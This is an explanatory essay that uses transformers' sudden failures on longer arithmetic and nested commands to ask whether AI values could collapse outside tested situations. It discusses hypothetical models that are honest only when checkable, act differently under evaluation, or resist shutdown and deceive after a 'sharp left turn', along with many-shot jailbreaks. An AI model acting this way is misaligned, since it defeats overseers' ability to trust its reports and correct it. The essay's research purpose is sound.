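# Sudden collapse past the training length in transformers, and whether AI values could fail the same way

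## What length and compositional generalization are, and how they can fail

Length generalization is a model's ability to solve problems longer than any in its training data. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new or deeper combinations of parts that the model learned separately. Researchers test transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, for both abilities because a transformer can solve nearly every problem of a familiar length and then get nearly every slightly longer one wrong. AI developers face a similar gap because they can check a model's conduct in only a limited set of situations, and people then use the model in others.

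### How a transformer handles a sequence

A transformer works on tokens, small pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. It turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them, and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce a long answer, the software repeatedly picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

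Transformers move information between tokens through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, defined attention as a weighted sum. For each token, the network scores how well the other tokens match it, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. For example, when a model is about to write the seventh digit of a sum, nearly all the weight should fall on the seventh digits of the two numbers and on whatever shows the carry.

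A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the network needs another signal to tell 12 from 21, which positional encoding supplies. An absolute encoding attaches a vector to each place in the sequence (first, second, third), while a relative encoding feeds the distance between two tokens into the attention scores. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, also trained models with no positional encoding. These can still recover order, because each token in a transformer that generates text attends only to the tokens before it.

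Some models learn a separate vector for each position up to a fixed maximum and have none for positions beyond it. Vaswani and colleagues preferred a formula built from sine and cosine waves, which gives a vector for any position, partly because they thought it might let the model extrapolate to longer sequences. But a network may not be able to use vectors unlike those it trained on, and *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) starts from this mismatch.

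### A worked example: adding two numbers

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained small transformers to add two numbers of 1 to 40 digits each and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. Suppose such a model correctly answers almost every new problem with numbers of up to 40 digits. How accurate should we expect it to be at 41, 60 and 100 digits?

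Kazemnejad and colleagues describe the setup in a general form. A function λ assigns each problem a length, and for some threshold L, experimenters train the model on problems with λ ≤ L and test it on problems with λ > L. In the addition example, λ counts digits and L is 40, but λ can also count tokens or the depth of a chain of reasoning. The tested range is the set of lengths, depths or kinds of situation on which developers have trained or evaluated a model. If they have used only sums of up to 40 digits, the tested range ends at 40, and longer sums represent the inputs the model receives later.

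There are about 10⁸⁰ pairs of 40-digit numbers, and the model trained on 30 million examples. It cannot be looking up the answers to new 40-digit sums, so it must have learned some rule. Its success up to 40 digits does not show which rule it learned.

The rule that schools teach is carrying. Start with the units; in each column add the two digits and the carry from the column before; write down the last digit of the total, and carry 1 if the total is ten or more. With aᵢ and bᵢ for the digits in column i, counted from the right, cᵢ for the answer digit and kᵢ for the carry that leaves the column:

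cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + kᵢ₋₁) mod 10

kᵢ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + kᵢ₋₁ ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

Experimenters often train models to write the answer backwards, units first. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) explains that this helps because each new digit then depends only on two digits and a carry. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible combinations of these inputs, and short sums contain all of them. The rule is the same for numbers of any length, so a model that had learned carrying and could also find the right pair of digits for each column would get sums of 41, 60 and 100 digits right.

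Now suppose it had learned something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, describe a rule that throws away every digit past the training length n and then adds what is left perfectly:

f(a, b) = (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ)

With n = 4, the rule turns 91,234 + 15,678 into 1,234 + 5,678, so the model answers 6,912 instead of 106,912. With n = 40, the rule agrees with addition on every sum of up to 40 digits, so no test in that range can expose it. From 41 digits on, it is wrong every time, by at least 10⁴⁰. Xu and colleagues derive the rule for absolute positional encodings, in an idealized analysis that assumes unlimited training. Their small models, trained on sums of four and five digits, behaved much as the analysis predicts.

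A rule of this kind is a shortcut, meaning that it gives the right answers inside the tested range but is not the intended rule. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) similarly contrast the correct algorithm with a "spurious solution" that works only for certain lengths. Addition has many possible shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on 10-digit sums often went wrong at 11 digits by adding the digits next to the right ones. The models seem to have added correctly but picked the wrong column.

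Some shortcuts are much harder to detect. For models with relative encodings, Xu and colleagues calculate that the learned rule fails only when a carry must pass through n − 1 consecutive columns, each with digits that add up to nine. For n = 40, the chance of this happening in a random sum is below 1 in 10³⁹. Random testing at 100 digits would almost certainly miss the flaw, though someone who knew what triggers it could write a failing sum in a minute.

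### Scoring the answers

Most of these experiments report exact-match accuracy, the share of answers in which every symbol is right. A 100-digit answer with 99 correct digits counts as a failure. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still uses this measure. It trains models on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, tests them at 20 to 60, and counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, including the one that marks the end.

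Such a strict measure turns small errors into visible losses. If a model has learned carrying but gets one digit in a thousand wrong at random, its chance of getting all n digits right is 0.999ⁿ, which falls slowly as n grows. The table below compares this model with the two described above. The figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment, and leave out the extra digit that a final carry can add.

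| What the model learned | 40 digits | 41 digits | 60 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying, without slips | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carrying, with one slip per thousand digits | 96% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| Adding only the last 40 digits | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 40 digits the worst rule in the table scores higher than the model that has learned to carry and occasionally slips.

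A second figure, the extension ratio, is the longest length that a model solves reliably divided by its longest training length. A model trained to 40 digits and reliable at 100 has a ratio of 2.5, as Zhou and colleagues reported for their best run. The model that adds only the last 40 digits has a ratio of 1. Zhou and colleagues' other runs, some of which differed only in their random starting weights, varied widely at 100 digits, so the best run and a typical run give different ratios. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) still described large ratios as difficult to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning.

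### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional generalization concerns structure more than size. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) give the example of a person who learns the invented verb "dax" and immediately understands "dax twice". They built a set of simple commands, SCAN, in which a model must turn a phrase such as "jump thrice" into the actions JUMP JUMP JUMP. In one test, the training data includes "jump" only on its own, but includes other verbs both alone and in longer phrases. The model must then carry out the longer phrases with "jump". Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one word at a time, but researchers have since used the same commands to test transformers.

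Commands can also nest inside one another. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) uses a small artificial language of operations on strings of letters. In it, "remove_first" takes two strings and drops the first, "echo" repeats the last letter of a string, and "reverse" turns a string around. The command

echo remove_first D K , E F

unfolds from the inside. Dropping D K leaves E F, and echoing E F gives E F F. Putting "reverse" in front adds one more level and changes the answer to F F E. A model that had learned each operation, and the practice of applying them from the inside out, could go on to commands nested five or ten deep. A model that had learned a table of common two-step patterns would do well on two-step commands and have nothing to go on at three.

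*Compositionality decomposed* separates two abilities. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts in pairings that never occurred in training, and productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training. Productivity is length generalization in another setting. A transformer trained for the paper in 2019 found it harder than systematicity, scoring 0.92 on ordinary test commands, 0.72 on new pairings and 0.50 on longer sequences. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes a way to measure how compositional a test is. The parts should be about as frequent in the test as in training, and their combinations should differ as much as possible. The paper also says it is unclear under what conditions transformers can generalize compositionally at all.

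### Three shapes past the tested range

Plot accuracy against length or depth, and the curve can do one of several things after the point where training stopped.

Accuracy past the training length can collapse from near-perfect to near-zero over a small increase in length, which many papers call a cliff. It can also decline gradually, with no single breaking point. *ORION* (2026) found both patterns in one experiment, which trained transformers on a task with a variable number of steps and tested them past the training depth. At 1.25 times that depth, two models with an absolute position encoding had fallen to accuracies of 0.04 and 0.03. Two others with a rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, were still at 0.85 and 0.84 and continued to decline slowly.

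The remaining possibility is that accuracy doesn't fall past the training length, at least as far as anyone has tested. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to count from one number to another. Models trained on sequences of 60 or more stayed near perfect up to 150, the longest length tested. Models can come close to this on addition too. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) reports strong results at 100 digits after training on at most 20, with an encoding that marks each digit's place within its number.

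Real accuracy curves do not always fit these categories neatly. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) joined existing programming problems into larger ones and tested leading models on them. In the steepest case reported for the strongest model, accuracy fell from 94% on single problems to 35% on three joined together. If the three parts had failed independently, accuracy would have been about 83%. The drop is too steep to look like an accumulation of random errors, but 35% is still far from zero. A curve can also change shape as length increases. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 large models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens and found mostly steady decline up to 128,000 tokens, then a sharp split between models. It also notes that comparing two summary scores hides sudden drops. In the addition example, someone who tested only at 40 and 100 digits could not tell a collapse at 41 digits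 from a gradual decline.

### From sums to values

Longer sums are one case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives later. Typing errors are a more everyday case. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added them to the questions of a multiple-choice knowledge test. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, fell gradually and mildly as the share of corrupted words rose, dropping from 53.7% to 46.3% when three quarters of the words were corrupted.

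Value behavior is what a model does where honesty, harm or loyalty to its instructions is at stake. Suppose an AI system that keeps a company's accounts finds a costly mistake in entries it made a month earlier. Working out the correct figures takes competence, but whether the system reports the mistake or quietly alters the old entries is value behavior. Its developers may have tested hundreds of similar cases before release, most of them short and involving little money, and seen an honest report nearly every time. In use, the system may run for weeks, with larger sums at stake and other AI systems checking its work.

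For addition, the distance from the tested range is a number of digits. For the bookkeeping system, it could be the length of the task, the size of the loss, the chance of discovery or some mixture of these, and it is not obvious which corresponds to the 41st digit. A collapse would mean honest reports in nearly all the tested cases and concealment in nearly all cases slightly beyond them. The question is whether the collapses measured on sums, nested commands and similar tasks give any reason to expect a collapse like this.

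## The case that values could break the same way

The argument that an AI system's values could collapse outside the tested range has five premises:

1. Good behavior inside the tested range is consistent with many different internal rules.
2. Training does not reliably pick the rule that the developers intended.
3. Rules that agree everywhere inside the range can part suddenly outside it, at a point that nothing inside the range reveals.
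4. Developers train and test values on a limited range of situations.
5. Powerful AI systems will act in situations outside that range.

In experiments with small models, training on correct sums can produce something very like the rule that adds only the last 40 digits. This supports the first three premises for addition, but it is still an open question whether they hold for values.

No one seems to have published the whole argument. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems try to do what people want, have defended most of its premises separately, usually without mentioning length generalization. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues probably come closest in *You Are What You Eat* (2025). They argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and therefore behave differently elsewhere, so standard testing cannot give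 enough assurance of safety. Their argument applies to arithmetic as well as values, but they do not use failures in one as a precedent for failures in the other. Writers who do discuss collapses tend to draw conclusions about reasoning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did so in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, which cites the failures of reasoning models from 2025 on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

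### Honest, or honest where someone could check

The bookkeeping system's developers want it to follow the rule "be honest", but training might instead produce "be honest where someone could check". To test the system, they plant errors in a set of accounts and see whether it reports them. Because they planted the errors, they can check every report, so both rules lead to honest reports throughout the test. But when the system finds an error that nobody else could find, only the first rule requires it to report the error.

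Developers can easily test addition past the training length by writing a 41-digit sum and checking the answer with a few lines of code. It is harder to test whether a system stays honest when developers can't check its reports, because they can only grade a report if they already know the truth. They can stage a case that looks uncheckable, but a system that recognizes the staging will be honest whether it learned to be honest always or only when it can be checked.

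*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through a more detailed version. In its scenario, an AI protects a diamond using plans too complicated for people to follow. People judge each plan by the AI's predicted camera footage, but a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake could produce footage in which the diamond looks safe. So the developers train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

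Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the AI has worked out about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Both give the same answers to the training questions, so they have the same loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce), but their answers differ when the footage is misleading. Christiano and colleagues write that training could plausibly produce the direct translator, but they see no guarantee that it would. If people get some of the training answers wrong, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and so has a lower loss than the direct translator.

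In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a more sweeping version of the argument. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the AI gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. All the evidence before that date fits both rules. He concludes that because infinitely many misaligned rules fit any set of test results, safety testing can at best give an illusion of success.

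I expect few engineers would accept that step, and the addition example shows why. Infinitely many rules also agree with addition up to 40 digits, including one that switches to subtraction on a chosen date, yet some models keep adding correctly well past their training length. Training tends to produce some rules rather than others, and nothing in it would favor a rule with an arbitrary date. "Honest where someone could check" is a more serious possibility, because developers can reward or penalize only what they can check. Arvan's premise about limited testing is stronger. No safety test has given a model real power over humanity, so developers have to extrapolate from simulations.

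### Which rule training picks

Research on sums and research on values overlap most directly in this premise. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024), a theoretical paper that does not concern values, considers models flexible enough for several solutions to fit the training data. If only some of those solutions extend to longer inputs, then according to the paper there is no reason to presume that training picks one of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues argue that an AI system can come to pursue an undesired goal even when its developers have specified the right one.

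None of this says that the wrong rule is the likelier one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a reason why it might be. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a heuristic that complies in most training cases could be much simpler. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to show how simplicity can win. Let ℓ be a solution's average loss, λ a measure of its complexity and n the number of training examples. In Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible solution by how well it fits the data, each solution carries a penalty of roughly

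nℓ + λ log n

and the solution with the smaller penalty dominates. Suppose the intended solution has the lower loss but is more complex. The simpler, misaligned one still dominates as long as

n / log n < (λ_intended − λ_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_intended)

If the complexity gap were 50 and the loss gap 0.001, to use made-up figures, the simpler solution would dominate up to about 670,000 examples, and the intended one would dominate after that. But if both solutions give the same answers on all the training data, as the two reporters do, the loss gap is zero, and the simpler one dominates however many examples of the same kind the developers add.

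There are two reasons for caution. First, the formula describes Bayesian inference, but neural networks learn by gradient descent, which may only roughly resemble it. Second, the simpler rule may be the good one. "Be honest" is shorter, at least in words, than "be honest where someone could check". In an experiment that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized and only later moved to a more complex one that memorized.

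The blog post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a truly aligned AI would probably not tell its graders everything they most wanted to hear, so they would give it lower scores even on familiar cases. If so, the intended rule also has the higher loss, and more training of the same kind makes the problem worse.

### Soares's sharp left turn

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made the best-known argument that alignment could fail suddenly. He argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that some AI system's abilities will at some point begin to generalize far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment will not generalize with them. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn".

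The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that spread an animal's genes, and it gave our ancestors hunger and a sex drive, which served that end well enough. Humans later became able to reason about spreading their genes, but they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

Soares compares learning general skills to sliding into a well, and argues that no similar well draws a system toward the goals its developers intended. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking because those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies every case of counting apples. A system pushed far enough will tend to find that structure. But accurate thinking can serve almost any goal, so learning it doesn't lead a system to the intended ones. Worse, staying in operation helps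 with nearly every goal, so a more capable system has reasons to override whatever training made it accept being shut down.

Soares illustrates this with a fictional laboratory team called OpenMind. The team trains AI systems in games and simulations to follow objectives stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the team decides that alignment was easy. After the turn, the system starts to resist shutdown and to deceive. Soares expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the turn and create a false sense of security. Soares also admits that people who doubt the argument may see nothing to change their minds until it is too late.

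The sharp left turn differs from a failed sum in two ways. First, a model that gets every 41-digit sum wrong has lost the skill, whereas Soares expects skills to remain and only alignment to fail. Second, the model that fails at 41 digits has not changed since its last correct answer, while the sharp left turn happens because the system has become more capable. The experiments on sums therefore support Soares only on the point that excellent test results can come before a sudden failure. The rest of his argument relies heavily on an analogy with evolution. An early reply to the post objected that a single analogy proves little unless someone works out where AI development resembles evolution and where it doesn't. It also asked whether raising a child might count as another real example.

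Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, broke the argument into separate claims: capabilities will generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that worked before will fail during this transition, and humans won't be able to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they can't find a fix. They list suddenness as an optional addition that would raise the risk. On their account, alignment could fail disastrously without any collapse in the sense used here.

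Krakovna and colleagues also suggest how the transition could be sudden. A system may improve steadily at many skills while one missing ability limits them all, and when it gains that ability, the other skills become far more effective. The missing ability could be an understanding of its own training and deployment. In another mechanism, a system with a memory accumulates knowledge as it runs, and the alignment methods work until that knowledge reaches some critical point. This is the closest thing to a length effect in the literature on the sharp left turn, because the main change is how long the system has been running. But all of these mechanisms explain a jump in capabilities, and they left the mechanisms by which alignment techniques would fail for a later post.

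### Kinds of distance from the training data

The premise that powerful AI will act outside the tested range doesn't specify how far outside or in what direction. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd (2026) argues that the direction matters a great deal. Herd spent about two decades in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain, including one that recognized common objects. Herd describes the training data as an island, using forks as the example.

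Suppose the network has trained on metal forks with three to five tines. A new fork of similar design is near the shore of the island, where Herd places most current safety tests. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, differs in almost every respect and is far out to sea. An ordinary metal fork with six tines is in a bay, surrounded by training data on most dimensions but outside it on one. If the network had seen forks with three and five tines but none with four, a four-tined fork would be in a lake, a gap between familiar examples.

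A 41-digit sum is outside the training range only in its length, since the digits, layout and operation are all familiar. For a model that has seen "jump" alone and other verbs with "thrice", the command "jump thrice" is closer to a gap inside the range. Herd places the step from chatbot to running the world far outside the range, where developers would at least have reason to expect trouble. A bookkeeping system that finds a familiar kind of error, but with a hundred times more money at stake, is outside the range in only one respect, like the long sum. The length experiments bear most directly on cases like this, because they show that leaving the range on a single dimension can be enough to cause a collapse.

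But the map has only two dimensions, while a language model represents each token with thousands of numbers. A new situation will often differ from the training data in many ways at once, so pure bays may be less common in practice than in experiments with sums.

Herd makes no claim about how suddenly behavior would fail. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of extra training on documents about aligned AI faded gradually as the tests moved further from that training. Herd proposes extending the range of situations that training covers to include the decisions that matter most, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control, or what to do when a strong argument suggests that the model's real goal is not the one in its instructions. Even if this works, the wider range will still have limits. Herd also warns that the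 training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system about its goals.

### A weak claim and a strong one

People who accept the five premises can draw a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that smooth test results cannot rule out a collapse of values beyond the tested range. The strong conclusion is that values probably will collapse there.

Santos-Grueiro's *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of the weak claim. A test observes a finite set of interactions. If two hypotheses about a system's values assign the same probability to every test result, no analysis of the results can tell them apart, even if they differ completely about everything else. The problem gets worse if the system can detect signs of a test and adjust to them. To show that such a system is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small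 language model, to comply when the prompt openly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. Because the training targeted this behavior, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests remain informative, and an example with invented figures shows what they can and cannot do. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the bookkeeping system is honest, a 30% chance that it is careless and sometimes conceals errors even in ordinary cases, and a 10% chance that it is honest only where someone could check. A long run of perfect results all but rules out the careless system. The chance that the system is really honest rises to about 86%, and the chance that it is honest only where someone could check rises to about 14%. The odds between these two remain six to one,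 however many more tests of the same kind the developer runs.

The weak claim is easy to defend because it applies to finite tests of almost anything, including bridges and new employees. The experiments on sums make it more worrying for neural networks in particular, since they show that training does, in practice, produce rules that look perfect and then fail. Defending the strong claim would require showing that the 10% in the example should be much larger, and that a system with the wrong rule would change its behavior abruptly. Soares holds something close to the strong claim, calling the failure of alignment predictable. Christiano and colleagues need only the weak one. They do not say which reporter training would find, but they consider the possibility of the wrong one reason enough to look for a better method.

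## Two arguments that values would not break this way

Adding two 41-digit numbers has little in common with deciding whether to report a bookkeeping error, and two different arguments start from that fact. The hopeful argument is that a language model learns values as broad concepts from an enormous amount of human writing, while the small models in the length experiments had to learn an exact procedure from a narrow set of examples. A broad concept can survive small errors that would make a sum wrong.

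The other, gloomier argument is that a capable system tends to correct its mistakes of skill, because it keeps seeing where it went wrong, but nothing outside the system corrects its values. A system with slightly wrong aims would therefore keep pursuing them competently, without ever reaching a limit past which it becomes confused.

Most people who make these arguments are responding to Soares's claim that capabilities generalize better than alignment. They do not discuss length generalization, so applying their arguments to failed sums goes beyond what they wrote.

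### Judging is easier than doing

Beren Millidge's hopeful argument in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) starts from a conjecture made in passing in a paper on training language models with human feedback. In such training, a reward model scores answers, and a policy (the model that people will use) learns to write answers that score well. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. Millidge takes this as a hint that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about.

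Some of the support comes from engineering. A reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large model, and developers have never had to put much effort into it. Language models' ethical judgments are also not obviously worse than people's, since the training text contains people's judgments. And a system that is unsure about an outcome can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, whereas acting in an uncertain world requires exploring in just the right way.

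Millidge also cites theoretical results on how much easier it is to check a proof than to find one, and adds a comparison with people. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Adults usually fail because they don't know what they want or can't achieve it, not because they mistake a bad outcome for a good one. Millidge concludes that models learn human values almost entirely as a by-product of learning to predict text.

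A calculation with made-up figures shows why breadth might help. Suppose a model takes 101 small steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. If the steps are the digits of a sum, all of them must be right, which happens about once in 42,000 attempts. But if they are clues to whether a report is honest, and the majority decides, the model almost never reaches the wrong answer.

But this only covers independent slips. The model that adds only the last 40 digits makes no slips, because it follows the wrong rule perfectly. In the diamond example, a fake that looks real on camera makes every clue taken from the footage wrong at once. The comparison with proofs is also weak. Checking a 41-digit sum takes about as much work as adding the numbers, and one reader objected that getting from proofs to values requires much more argument.

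There is a bigger gap between judging and acting. A system may understand honesty very well and still be honest only where someone could check. Millidge partly concedes this, admitting to not fully understanding how training instills values in an agent. Millidge also warns that a policy trained directly against a much weaker reward model may find answers that fool the reward model. Such training in effect searches for inputs outside the range where the reward model works.

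### What human evolution can show

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) disputes the analogy Soares relies on most. Pope argues that human abilities took off because culture eased an unusual bottleneck. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but the animal passes on only its genes, so what it learned is lost when it dies. Once people could hand down knowledge through culture, some of that learning began to accumulate.

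Pope estimates that a brain, at two updates per second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers have no similar speedup available, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small learners and deleting each one.

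Pope argues that people who use condoms are not an example of a system that behaved well in training and then went wrong in use, because nobody alive today trained in the ancestral environment. Every brain learns afresh from its own rewards and experience, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs on different data. If that is right, transformers' failures on long sums are in one respect a better precedent than evolution for how AI values might fail, because they involve a single trained model being given new inputs.

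Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up sharply, either because AI systems do AI research or because they gather their own training data, but expects alignment techniques to mostly survive. The post lists eight such techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities. Pope expects no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance, only problems that ordinary engineering can fix. Pope worries more about systems that refine their own training data, since feedback loops could move them away from human values, and calls for experiments that combine items from the two lists and measure the interference. One reply was that the listed advances are small and that people should worry about large ones.

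Pope argues, as a general principle, that training a model to do X in circumstance Y mainly makes it do things like X in circumstances like Y. This is reassuring only if the model treats situations as similar when people do. People consider a 41-digit sum very similar to a 40-digit one, but a model can add 40-digit numbers reliably and still collapse at 41 digits.

### Training as the choice of a character

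*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, gives a more detailed reason for hope. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next words of a vast collection of text. According to the paper, it has to represent the people in a novel or a web forum argument to predict the text, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant. On the paper's account, this post-training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

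*The persona selection model* describes post-training as a way of weighing evidence. Pre-training leaves the model with a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example strengthens the hypotheses that predicted the response and weakens those that predicted something else. In symbols, with xᵢ for the prompts and yᵢ for the responses used in training:

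P(persona | training) ∝ P(persona) × P(y₁ | x₁, persona) × P(y₂ | x₂, persona) × …

This explains some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. In both cases, a person who showed the trained behavior would be more likely to show the other behavior too. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader misbehavior doesn't appear, presumably because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice.

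The idea is encouraging for the bookkeeping system, because an honest character should carry over to cases that no test covered. Someone who readily reports small errors will probably report large ones too, whereas no similar trait connects 40-digit sums with 41-digit ones.

But human writing also includes many people who are honest only when they might get caught. Such a character and an honest one would act the same in training examples that the developers can check, so training on those examples doesn't change the relative odds of the two that pre-training set.

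The model does not rule out sudden changes either, because a prompt can keep shifting the Assistant's character after training ends. Marks and colleagues use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, prompts filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. As an invented example, suppose the odds against a fully compliant character start at a million to one, and each example is twice as likely to come from such a character as from any other. The probability of a fully compliant character is still under 1% after 13 examples, but it is about 50% after 20 and over 99% after 27. Steadily accumulating evidence would then produce something close to a collapse.

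Marks and colleagues also leave open how much of a system's behavior the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the language model is a neutral simulator, like an operating system that the character runs on. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might drop the act in extreme situations. In between, post-training could create a simple mechanism for switching between characters, which works on familiar inputs but may fail on very different ones. An honest Assistant is fully reassuring only if the neutral simulator view is close to the truth.

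In one experiment, however, the Assistant's preferences affected text outside its own part of the conversation. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task it prefers and one it strongly prefers to avoid, and had it continue the user's text. When heads meant the preferred task, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The model Anthropic built it from showed no such preference. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle much. They expect that far more post-training could make personas a worse guide, but they noticed no such change during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

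### Twenty-four traits

If training selects a whole character, strengthening one trait should also strengthen the traits that usually accompany it, and the method should matter little. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (October 2026), Hunter, Terry and colleagues tested how far this holds for 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and self-preservation.

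They worked with Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before post-training) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. To strengthen a trait, they described it in a system prompt, showed the model eight examples, trained it on 50 demonstrations, or used reinforcement learning with another model's score for the trait as the reward. Not every method suited every model. They then measured all 24 traits, with at least 100 test questions for each and a language model scoring the answers from 0 to 100. They define the spillover from trait A to trait B as

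S(A → B) = (score for B after strengthening A) − (score for B before)

with the scores first converted to a standardized log-odds scale, so that changes in different traits are comparable. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the target.

The table shows how well various signals predicted the spillover from training on demonstrations. A rank correlation of 1 means the signal ranked all the effects correctly, and 0 means it didn't help predict their order.

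| Signal | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait, same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 at best |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' own forecasts | 0.24 |

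Different models trained on the same demonstrations were therefore more alike than two copies of one model, one trained on demonstrations and the other with reinforcement learning. Using the same method on different models also gave correlations of 0.83 for system prompts, 0.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.54 for examples in the prompt. Hunter and colleagues think this is a problem for the strong form of the persona selection model, which does not explain why the choice of method should systematically change the side effects. They still call the persona selection model directionally correct. Three clusters of traits appeared in all three language models, and the links between traits partly matched those in people.

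Defenders of the persona selection model could reply that demonstrations and rewards expose a model to different text, so they might count as evidence for different characters even when the target trait is the same. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their demonstrations never isolated a single trait. They also ran each combination only once, and much of the spillover did not depend on the target trait. Qwen3.5-9B tended to drift back toward its base version whatever trait they trained.

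Some of the side effects would worry a developer. Training on demonstrations of cooperation made models less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. Training models to claim sentience increased self-preservation by 1.10 on the standardized scale, the largest increase in a harmful trait from training on a harmless-looking one. These results make it risky to infer a model's whole character from a few good traits. But the experiment used short answers and did not vary how far the questions were from the training data, so it can't show whether behavior collapses as that distance grows.

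### Mistakes that nothing corrects

The gloomier argument comes from an August 2026 blog post written at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. The same post defended the case for a collapse by arguing that a truly aligned AI might get lower scores from its graders. But its author does not think the main obstacle is a model becoming confused about what its developers want.

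Suppose that, by a fluke of the training data, a model learns to start the answer to almost any logarithm problem with the digit 2. It then uses logarithms in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The program gives absurd results, so the model finds the error and redoes the calculation without the habit, and no developer has to step in. Any agent trying to achieve something gets this kind of feedback all the time.

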